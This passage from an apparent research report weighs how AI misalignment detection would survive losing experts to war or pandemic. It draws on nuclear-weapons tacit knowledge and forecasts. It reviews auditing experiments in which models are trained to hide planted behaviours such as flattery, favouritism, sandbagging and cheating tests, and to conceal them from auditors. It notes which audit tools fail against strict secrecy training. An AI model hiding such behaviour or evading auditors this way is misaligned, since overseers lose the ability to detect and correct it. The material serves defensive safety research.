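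Part of their evidence comes from interviews with American designers, which MacKenzie describes in detail in the book version, *Knowing Machines*. In the late 1980s, the United States had about fifty good designers. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The designers used computer models with up to a million lines of code, but needed experience to know which parts of a model's output to trust. One designer tried to put the whole craft into a secret textbook but could not.

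The other part is the record of countries that built the bomb after the United States.

| Country | What the designers started with | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear physics and a basic design idea | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | 4 |
| Britain | Former members of the British team at Los Alamos | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and some shredded but legible notes | About 9 |

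Britain sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and they later compiled a manual from memory so that their country could copy the Nagasaki bomb. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and the team changed the design twice.

MacKenzie raises most of the objections himself. The times in the table include making the plutonium or uranium, which was usually the larger job, and they depend on each government's funding and urgency. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to claim that written knowledge was not enough, though the minority who favoured a ban agreed with that claim. Later teams also knew that a bomb was possible and could learn related skills from the nuclear power industry. A crude weapon might need far less expertise than the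 advanced ones the designers worked on.

The first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which is the hardest fact for the argument to explain. Teams with little or no contact with earlier designers re-created enough of the skill to succeed, though the work was slow and expensive. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and the way people think about the weapons.

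Iraq's nuclear weapons programme shows the limits of buying equipment in place of expertise. Before 1991, Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies and collected the published science thoroughly, but it was short of skilled people and still had no final, practical bomb design. The shortage of people was not the only cause, because an Israeli raid had disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981.

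### Fogbank

The United States itself lost a small piece of this know-how. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began work on extending the life of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It needed more of a secret material called Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, explains that this was difficult because the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant had also stopped work in the 1990s and no longer existed, leaving only a pilot plant for small test batches.

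In March 2007, engineers developed a tentative process for making Fogbank, but the material had problems in its final tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, the agency made Fogbank a top priority that September, failed again, and found a workable method a year later. GAO puts the cost of solving the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late.

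Los Alamos gave its own account in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the weapons laboratories, identifies an impurity as the answer. The old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and the modern ingredient was too pure. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know that the impurity mattered, so this was not tacit knowledge, and they could not have written it down. Better records would have saved some of the work but would still have lacked the most important fact.

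Critics dispute the popular story that the United States forgot how to make its own bombs. The NNSA identified Fogbank at the start as one of the programme's highest risks, and sensibly planned to build the new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a cheaper and simpler substitute only late in the programme. GAO thinks that following the plan might have avoided the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit is evidence of terrible management, not of missing expertise. The NNSA replied, in a response the Center also published, that retirements had made an already difficult task harder, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

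These explanations are compatible, because losing the staff and the plant created the risk and poor management let it become a delay. The $69 million was about 3% of the $2.1 billion that the NNSA estimated it had spent on extending the life of its warheads between 2003 and 2008. The NNSA was rich and still had the rest of its scientists, and it recovered this skill fairly cheaply once it tried hard.

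In a less famous case from the same audit, the NNSA never recovered the ability to make a plastic it needed for the B61 bomb. It tried to develop a better plastic but could not get it to hold its shape, and eventually took the old plastic out of retired bombs. This was enough only because the military had dropped an outdated requirement and cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

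### Sudden deaths in Iran and on flight MH17

Violence can remove experts without the years of warning that retirement gives. In its war with Iran in June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers, according to Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France. He told the Associated Press that losing the whole group would set the programme back by years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a nuclear non-proliferation specialist, told the agency that the blueprints would survive and that less qualified substitutes would eventually get the job done. Both could be right, since the substitutes may well need several years.

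Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in the same month that it and the United States bombed the country's enrichment plants, so if the nuclear programme slows, it will be hard to tell how much the deaths contributed. Assassins had also killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran went on to enrich more uranium to higher levels. But enrichment is an industrial process with a large workforce, and weapon designers may be much harder to replace. Israel also chose its targets for their importance, so an epidemic or earthquake that killed the same number of people at random would probably do less damage.

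Early reports can greatly overstate how many experts died in a disaster. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, some of whom were on their way to an international AIDS conference in Melbourne. Early reports put the number of delegates at about 100, and President Obama repeated a similar figure, but the organisers later confirmed six. One was Joep Lange, a leading HIV researcher and former president of the International AIDS Society, but the others included campaigners and a World Health Organization press officer.

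HIV research was large enough to continue after Lange's death, although the statistical studies of scientists' deaths suggest that his collaborators probably suffered. Even a hundred deaths would have removed only a small share of HIV researchers, but that many would remove a large share of the people who can diagnose a misbehaving AI model if there are only a few hundred of them.

Case histories as a group exaggerate how often know-how disappears. Fogbank is famous because restarting its production went wrong, and a plant that restarts on time does not attract auditors or journalists. Some of the people who told the story also used it to argue for designing new warheads, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico points out. There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody notices a lost skill until somebody needs it, and the United States went for years without needing new Fogbank. These cases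 can therefore show how a recovery works and what slows it down, but not how likely a loss is.

### What would survive in AI safety

Much of what misalignment investigators use is easier to preserve than a laser. Papers, code and model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) are all files. Someone who runs the same code on the same weights should get much the same result, without worrying about an unnoticed impurity. But the files have to stay usable, which the model that OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face attack did not.

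Judgment about what a strange result means is harder to copy. Researchers' statements partly support this. Anthropic credited experience in explaining why it trusts its models' written reasoning most, and METR found its investigators' judgment better than that of its AI analysts. Both statements imply that experience matters, but neither organization said that experienced people couldn't write down what they know. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, which would mean giving two groups of newcomers the same written methods, letting only one group work alongside experienced investigators, and comparing the two groups' diagnoses.

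People can also come to trust a tool too much after those who understand it have left. When the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, its weapon designers came to rely more on their computer programs, and some senior staff left. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." A new team that inherited Anthropic's fallible tool for translating activations into text could easily make the same mistake.

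Misalignment diagnosis also lacks the clear test of success that all these engineers had. Laser builders could see whether their laser worked, and Fogbank's makers knew they had failed because the material did not pass its tests. An investigator who gets an AI agent's motive wrong may never find out. No test as decisive as a nuclear explosion can settle the disagreement between OpenAI and METR over the Hugging Face attack. MacKenzie notes that when scientists disagree about what an experiment should find, they have no independent way to establish who did it competently. A replacement team could therefore be much worse than the old one without anybody noticing. Researchers can reduce this problem by training models with a known hidden behaviour and checking whether a team finds it, but such models may be easier to diagnose than real cases.

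AI safety's youth is an advantage here, because people have been investigating AI agents like those of 2026 for only a few years, whereas weapon designers had decades of experience. MacKenzie sees no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it the first time, which would suggest that AI safety would take a few years to recover. By then, some of the lost judgment would be out of date because it concerned older models.

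The recovery would be much faster if some experienced people remained to teach, but teaching would take up their time. One of the inventors of the TEA laser told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year. The most helpful British laboratory became harder to reach as enquiries piled up. If a disaster left only a dozen experienced misalignment investigators, they would have to train newcomers while dealing with new incidents.

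The nuclear laboratories have tried to prepare for this by recording what their staff know. Los Angeles Times (1995) described scientists writing up the details of American bomb design in secret vaults because they feared the skills were disappearing. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still runs programmes to preserve knowledge and trains new staff. AI companies could do something similar at little cost by saving complete transcripts, usable copies of the models, and investigators' notes on the explanations they rejected and the one they accepted. The Fogbank case is an argument for keeping the raw material as well as the notes, since the investigators may not know which details matter.

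## Models and forecasts of war, pandemic and correlated loss

War and pandemic are the most obvious ways to lose more than half of the world's misalignment investigators at once. Such a loss has no close historical precedent, so the evidence has to come from forecasts, a few of them specifically about London and San Francisco, and from simple models of how losses combine.

### Nuclear war

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record in public tournaments, came closest to forecasting this kind of loss. In March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) pooled eight people's estimates of a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within a month. The group chose London because it seemed at high risk and is a hub for effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety.

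| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war within the month | 0.067% |
| If they do, a weapon hits central London | 18% |
| A well-informed Londoner fails to get out beforehand | 25% |
| The explosion kills someone who stayed | 78% |

Multiplying these gives about 24 deaths per million people. Excluding the highest and lowest, the individual forecasts ranged from 7 to 61 per million. For San Francisco, the group suggested 12 to 16. It advised against leaving major cities, because the danger reduced the average person's life expectancy by only about ten hours and moving would be a bigger nuisance.

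The forecast's intermediate steps are more useful than its death rate for judging detection capacity. Together, the first two give about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a strike on London that month. The last two imply that a strike would kill only about a fifth of the well-informed people who live there, because most would already have left. If so, most of the evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute would survive, but they would have no office and possibly no access to any company's models. The evacuation estimate is the least certain of the four. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast thought such people would not get out in time, which would roughly triple the share killed, to nearly 60%.

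In a new forecast that October, after Russia had begun to lose ground, seven forecasters from Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. If that happened, they gave a 9.6% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within another year, and if it spread, a 23% chance that a weapon would hit London. Together these give a 0.36% chance of a nuclear strike on London, or 0.02% with a month for each step instead of a year. The group recommended leaving London if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and an evaluator could usefully write that trigger into a contingency plan.

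The October numbers are less precise than they look. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that London would be hit within a month of the conflict spreading ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%. When asked directly for the chance of a strike on London in October, they gave 0.066%, about three times the figure implied by their step-by-step estimates. The group corrected a calculation error the day after publication, and about two weeks later said the estimates already seemed out of date.

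Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year, but this barely tests the forecast. Individual forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 42%, and a year without nuclear use was less than twice as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), better calibration is hard because only one war has involved nuclear weapons and only a handful of crises since have come close to nuclear use.

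In a newer and larger survey, Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. A Harvard Kennedy School summary defines this as a war that kills at least 10 million people. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the 21 years from 2024, those estimates equal about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

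The survey's figures do not estimate the risk of losing London or Berkeley. Experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across regional conflicts, and a war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions without harming Berkeley. A single weapon could also destroy central London and kill far fewer than 10 million people. The annual risk of losing London or the Bay Area this way is probably a few in a thousand at most, with a very wide margin of error.

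### Wars that miss both cities

A war can take investigators away from their work even if it never reaches where they live. Conscription is probably the least likely way, since neither Britain nor the United States has drafted anyone for more than fifty years. A government that wanted AI specialists would be more likely to reassign them. The UK institute is vulnerable to this because its staff already test how well models can hack computer systems. Ministers could move them to military cyber work with one decision, and the institute's headcount would not change. The American institute's shift from general AI safety to national security in 2025 was a mild, peacetime version of this.

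War could also cut experts off from the models they test and the computing power they use. A quarrel between Britain and the United States could suddenly end the UK institute's access to Mythos, and foreign staff might go home or lose permission to see sensitive systems. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets free computing credits from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models. If cyberattacks, power shortages or military demand reduced the supply of computing power, the companies would have a reason to cut off users who don't pay.

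A conventional war of this kind might pull investigators into other work without damaging any buildings in Berkeley or London. That loss would not show up in a count of investigators unless the count also recorded what they were working on.

### Pandemic

A pandemic would have to be much deadlier than the 1918 influenza to destroy the pool through deaths alone. Most estimates put that pandemic's toll between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and it killed unusually many young adults, who make up much of the AI safety field. In a pool of 300 investigators, a 5% death rate would kill about 15. A field growing 21% a year would replace that number in about three months. If three people held a rare skill and deaths were random, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 8,000.

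Infections cluster, so an outbreak in METR's shared building, or at a conference attended by a third of the investigators, could hit several small teams in the same week. An engineered disease could also be worse than any in the historical record. There seems to be no pandemic forecast specific to either city, and one would need to include death rates by age to be much use here.

Temporary illness is a more plausible problem than death. If 30% of investigators were too sick to work in the same fortnight, a three-person team would have a 66% chance of having at least one member out sick. Most work could wait until they recovered, but investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could not, especially during a lockdown that kept outside investigators at home.

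### Why backups fail together

Adding centres protects the field only from risks that the centres do not share. Reliability engineers model this by splitting each unit's risk of failure into one part specific to that unit and one shared with the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that each detection centre has a 5% chance of being out of action by the end of some period, and that a fifth of this risk comes from causes that would disable every centre at once. The shared risk is then 1% and each centre's own risk is about 4%. Two centres both fail if the shared event happens (1%) or if each fails for its own reasons (4% × 4%, or 0.16%). The total is about 1.16%, more than four times the 0.25% it would be if the centres' risks were independent.

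| Number of centres | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

A second centre greatly reduces the chance of losing every centre, but a third and fourth add almost nothing because the shared 1% risk remains. Cutting the shared risk is more effective than adding those extra centres. If two centres halved it to 0.5% while their total risk stayed at 5% each, the chance of losing both would fall to 0.70%, lower than the chance of losing all four centres with the original shared risk.

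Cities may share nearly all of their risk from nuclear war. One of Samotsvety's forecasters thought that, barring accidents, London would be a target only in a full-scale nuclear war, which would probably reach American cities too. The October figure for London was 0.36%, and the ratio between the cities that the group used in March implies about 0.2% for San Francisco. If the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both cities would be less than 1 in 100,000. If San Francisco is hit only in wars that also hit London, the chance is 0.2%, or about 280 times higher. A centre in Toronto might not help much in a full-scale war, although one in Singapore might.

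The model is crude because it treats a centre as either working or gone. There seems to be no estimate of the shared fraction for AI safety, so the figure of one fifth is a guess. But several shared causes are easy to identify, and most are unrelated to geography.

Shared donors are one source of correlated loss. METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropy, including the Audacious Project, and other non-profits depend on some of the same few funders. A METR branch in another city would survive an earthquake in Berkeley, but it would close along with the main office if the grants stopped.

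**Model providers** are another source of correlated loss, because outside evaluators rely on a few companies for access and computing credits. If one provider withdrew its models or restricted them for security reasons, evaluators on several continents would lose access to them on the same day.

Sharing an employer can also undo the protection that experts get from working in different places. Anthropic could spread its interpretability researchers over five cities and still close the whole team with one management decision.

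**Assumptions common to a close-knit community** are harder to see, because they can disable detection without removing anyone. If every group trusts the same kind of test and a new model defeats it, they will all miss the problem. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. The measure is also harsh, since a paper can't cite a replication published after it. Still, the result fits a field in which many groups know each other well and borrow each other's methods. A centre whose founders trained elsewhere might protect against shared blind spots better than another branch of METR.

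### Losing a rare skill

Losing half of the experts at random would probably remove less than half of their skills, because several people can share a skill. A skill that only one person holds has a 50% chance of disappearing, compared with 12.5% (0.5³) for a skill with three holders and about 0.1% for one with ten.

However, a field can have many rare skills. If 20 skills are each held by a different group of three people, the chance of losing at least one skill is 93%, and the expected number lost is two or three. Some of those might not matter, and a colleague with a related skill could perhaps rebuild others within weeks. But nobody seems to have listed the rare skills in misalignment detection, so it would be hard to know afterwards what was missing.

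Some jobs need several experts with different skills. If an investigation depends on a statistician, an interpretability researcher and someone who knows the company's logging system, and nobody can substitute for any of them, the chance that all three survive a random loss of half the pool is 12.5%.

Real disasters hit whole groups at once, so the risk of losing a skill depends heavily on where its holders live. If the pool is split equally between two cities and a disaster destroys one of them at random, a skill whose three holders all live in the same city has a 50% chance of disappearing, but it is certain to survive if one of them lives in the other city. If each holder's city were chosen by coin toss, the chance of loss would average 12.5% again, so geographic concentration raises the risk only to the extent that people with the same skill work near each other. In AI safety they do,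 with interpretability concentrated in the Bay Area and evaluation in London. Moving one of three specialists to the other city would therefore protect more capability than hiring a fourth in the same city.

### Recovery against the pace of AI

If a disaster halved the pool and it then grew at McAleese's 21% a year, it would take about 3.6 years to return to its old size. Without the disaster, the pool would have doubled in that time, so even after recovering it would be half the size it would otherwise have been. Growth of 10% a year seems more realistic for a field that has lost half its teachers, and at that rate recovery would take more than seven years.

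Recovery could also be much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new hires, and the rest came from existing researchers who switched to safety. At that rate, a halved team would return to its old size in about ten months. But the increase depended on having many healthy researchers who could switch, and on the alarm that followed the Hugging Face attack. The same thing might happen again after a shock that hit only safety staff, but a shock that hit all of OpenAI would leave far fewer people to reassign.

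A recovery of 3.6 years is long compared with the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that rate held, the models would make as much progress while the pool recovered as they would have made in about seven years at the old pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3, which would make it five to eleven years.

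The length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has grown faster still. METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would double about 15 times in 3.6 years, a more than 30,000-fold increase, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that far. But even if each doubling took four times as long, models would be able to complete tasks 13 times as long by the end of that period.

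In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths themselves were much less certain. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested and could change the trend.

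Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about a three-year gap in detection, because models are still improving quickly at real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes a newly rebuilt team's work more difficult.

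### Would AI development continue?

These comparisons all assume that developers keep working while the checkers recover. That assumption would be false for several leading companies after a nuclear strike on the Bay Area and London, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind is based in London. Most large data centres are elsewhere, but a company that had lost its researchers, its managers and much of its financing would probably not train another frontier model for years.

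Chinese developers would be the main exception. A war between Russia and NATO might not reach them, and they already release capable models that anyone can download. If they kept developing models while the Bay Area and London rebuilt, the world would have new advanced models but very few of the people who now know how to investigate such systems. The severity of this problem would depend partly on how much skill China has in detecting misalignment, and existing headcounts are too incomplete to show that.

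Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade during a war there would cut off new supply but leave the misalignment experts unharmed. AI development would slow but not stop, because chips already in data centres would keep working. The extra time would help the experts if they could still get computing power, but with chips scarce, companies might well give training and paying customers priority over tests.

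AI development would probably hold up better in a severe pandemic than in a nuclear war. Data centres need few people on site, and AI agents can already do some of the routine work. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, compared with 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A company with half its staff ill could therefore probably keep an existing training run going, but would struggle to start a new one. OpenAI says people are still central to its research, which suggests that losing many developers would slow it considerably.

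The size of the effect is uncertain, mainly because of AI assistance. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The models are improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff exaggerate or something else is slowing progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

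If METR is right, losing people matters less to developers than it did two years ago, and losing data centres matters more, because developers would lose their AI assistants as well as their training runs. If a pandemic halved Anthropic's current pace, the company would still improve its models about as fast as it did before October 2025. Its models would make more than three years of progress at that older pace before a halved pool of checkers recovered.

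The most dangerous case is probably a long conventional war that damages neither the cities nor the chip supply. AI development would speed up while the capacity to detect misalignment shrank, even without deaths in either city. Governments would want better AI for weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, and would pay companies to build it quickly. They would also want the people best at finding flaws in AI systems, and could assign them to attack the enemy's models. Secrecy would make it harder for the remaining outsiders to examine new systems.

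## Experiments on whether tools and AI systems can replace experts

If war or illness took most misalignment investigators from their work, the people left would still have the investigators' software and some very capable AI models. Experiments can show part of what those people could do with these tools, because researchers can plant a problem in a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave badly in a specific way and not to admit it. A second team knows that something is wrong and has to work out what, and the first team can then check the answer. *AuditBench* describes two games from 2025 with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately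 underperforming on tests.

Games like these are hard to repeat, because they need experts with free time, and nobody can play again after hearing the answer. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. The agent has no memory of earlier games, so the researchers could run more than 11,000 games.

### How often an AI auditor found a planted behaviour

The benchmark's main set consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are easy to see, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

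To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Most models would then admit to the behaviour if asked, so the researchers also trained them to keep it secret. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching secrecy produced 56 models.

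The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had 16 attempts to audit each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model, followed up on anything that looked odd, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any of the guesses was right.

Three of the tools get a model to produce text outside its usual role. Text completion gives it a fragment to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. The auditor could use each tool by hand or use an automated version, in which a second model wrote and ran many varied prompts and returned the results.

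| What the auditor had | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, the open-source auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

User sampling, an automated tool that makes a model write the user's side of a conversation, helped the auditor detect models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely noticed this favouritism through ordinary chat. With the tool, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the models treated staff from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with milder secrecy training.

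Tools that examine a model's internals were less useful. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, barely changed on the matching models trained on conversations, and fell by nearly four percentage points where the secrecy training was strict. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Individual tools still helped in some cases. With one that breaks activations into nameable features, the auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts on one model, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each of the automated prompting tools for text completion and prefilling.

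How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group, trained on documents with milder secrecy training, and 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations with stricter secrecy training. The documents describe the model's behaviour, and a model trained on them can be induced to repeat those descriptions, whereas the conversations only show examples of the behaviour. Automated text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58%, which implies only about 31% on the other models. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse.

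This is a problem for replacing experts with a toolkit, because nobody knows which group a future misaligned model would resemble. It may well be harder to detect than any of them. The planted behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which tends to leave traces that are relatively easy to find, and *AuditBench* warns that misalignment arising more diffusely could be harder to detect.

### What the auditor did with good evidence

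*AuditBench* also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. In two-thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never used it. When the agent read summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and many of its questions were about themes that Petri emphasises, such as self-preservation. Models altered to be more honest often reported misalignment they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

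The agent sometimes misread its evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. An internal tool gave the agent a strong clue by picking up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. *AuditBench* concludes that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. This supports the view that experts' judgment about where to look is what is scarce.

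These success rates are probably out of date, since much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 now exist. *AuditBench* predicts that the gap between evidence and conclusions will narrow as agents improve, but it has not closed. METR's analyst agents in the Hugging Face investigation ran on a far more capable model and still showed poor judgment. Stronger models may also be better at hiding things.

The more serious limitation is that all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. A real auditor must also recognise when a model has none, and allowing ten guesses per attempt would be generous if each wrong guess counted as a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor catches 58% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, it would flag about 6 that have a hidden behaviour and 18 that don't, so three in four alarms would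 be false, and someone would have to work out which.

### AI researchers that fix known failures

AI agents have done much better at removing misbehaviour that people have already identified. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to train a known failure out of a small open model. The study covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, excessive agreement with users, and complying with jailbreaks.

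Each agent read a survey of published methods, proposed one of its own, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks for that failure and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on each benchmark, so a method that improved results on all but one benchmark scored zero. The agents then tried again, with access to each other's results.

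The winning methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly worked in multi-turn audits with Petri. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. People with little expertise who use such a system would therefore need several good tests of each failure, or they could easily end up with a model that had only learned to pass one test.

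For comparison, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year in technical safety research, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents would cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 that eight hours of one researcher's time would cost at the study's rate.

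Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have looked good by luck. The human baseline was also weak on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The researchers at AI companies might have done better with more time and a reason to try harder.

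The study also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers for this kind of work. But all the agents had read the same survey of human research, and removing it from one run on excessive agreement cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents depended on experts' written knowledge, which would survive a disaster as long as somebody kept the files.

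In an early test on a more advanced system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result is less convincing than a similar score on an independent test would be.

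People had identified the ten failures and built the benchmarks, so none of this shows that the agents could find a problem nobody knew about. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as an open problem, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. They propose research on predicting new failures and on building a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure. In the meantime, they think people should choose the benchmarks. Existing benchmarks also need upkeep, because they become too easy for more capable models.

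### Designing a test for something new

METR researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of the capability tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, and METR staff then scored the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same tests, models improved rapidly on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

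The score of zero is hard to interpret, partly because Newsroom America gives neither the number of designs nor the number of judges. If METR scored five designs, models that produce a useful one 45% of the time could have failed on all five by chance. If it scored a hundred, the true rate is probably below 3%. There is also no reported score for human designers, and METR's staff may reject most human proposals too. The task was meant to measure progress in automating AI research generally, so the designs may not have been tests for misalignment.

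Even so, it is the closest of these experiments to what Anthropic failed to do before its incidents, which was to think of the right test. A model that improves quickly at tasks with checkable answers could train away a new failure soon after somebody builds a test for it, and still be little help in building the test. The judges were also the experts whose loss is in question. Without them, anyone left might not have known that the evaluation designs they received were useless.

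### What a non-specialist could do

The most informative experiment would give the same models to software engineers with no background in AI safety, let half of them use the tools, and compare their answers with those of specialists. *AuditBench* had no human auditors, and everyone in Chen and colleagues' human group had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The same design would test whether AI can replace specialists if participants audited *AuditBench*'s models instead.

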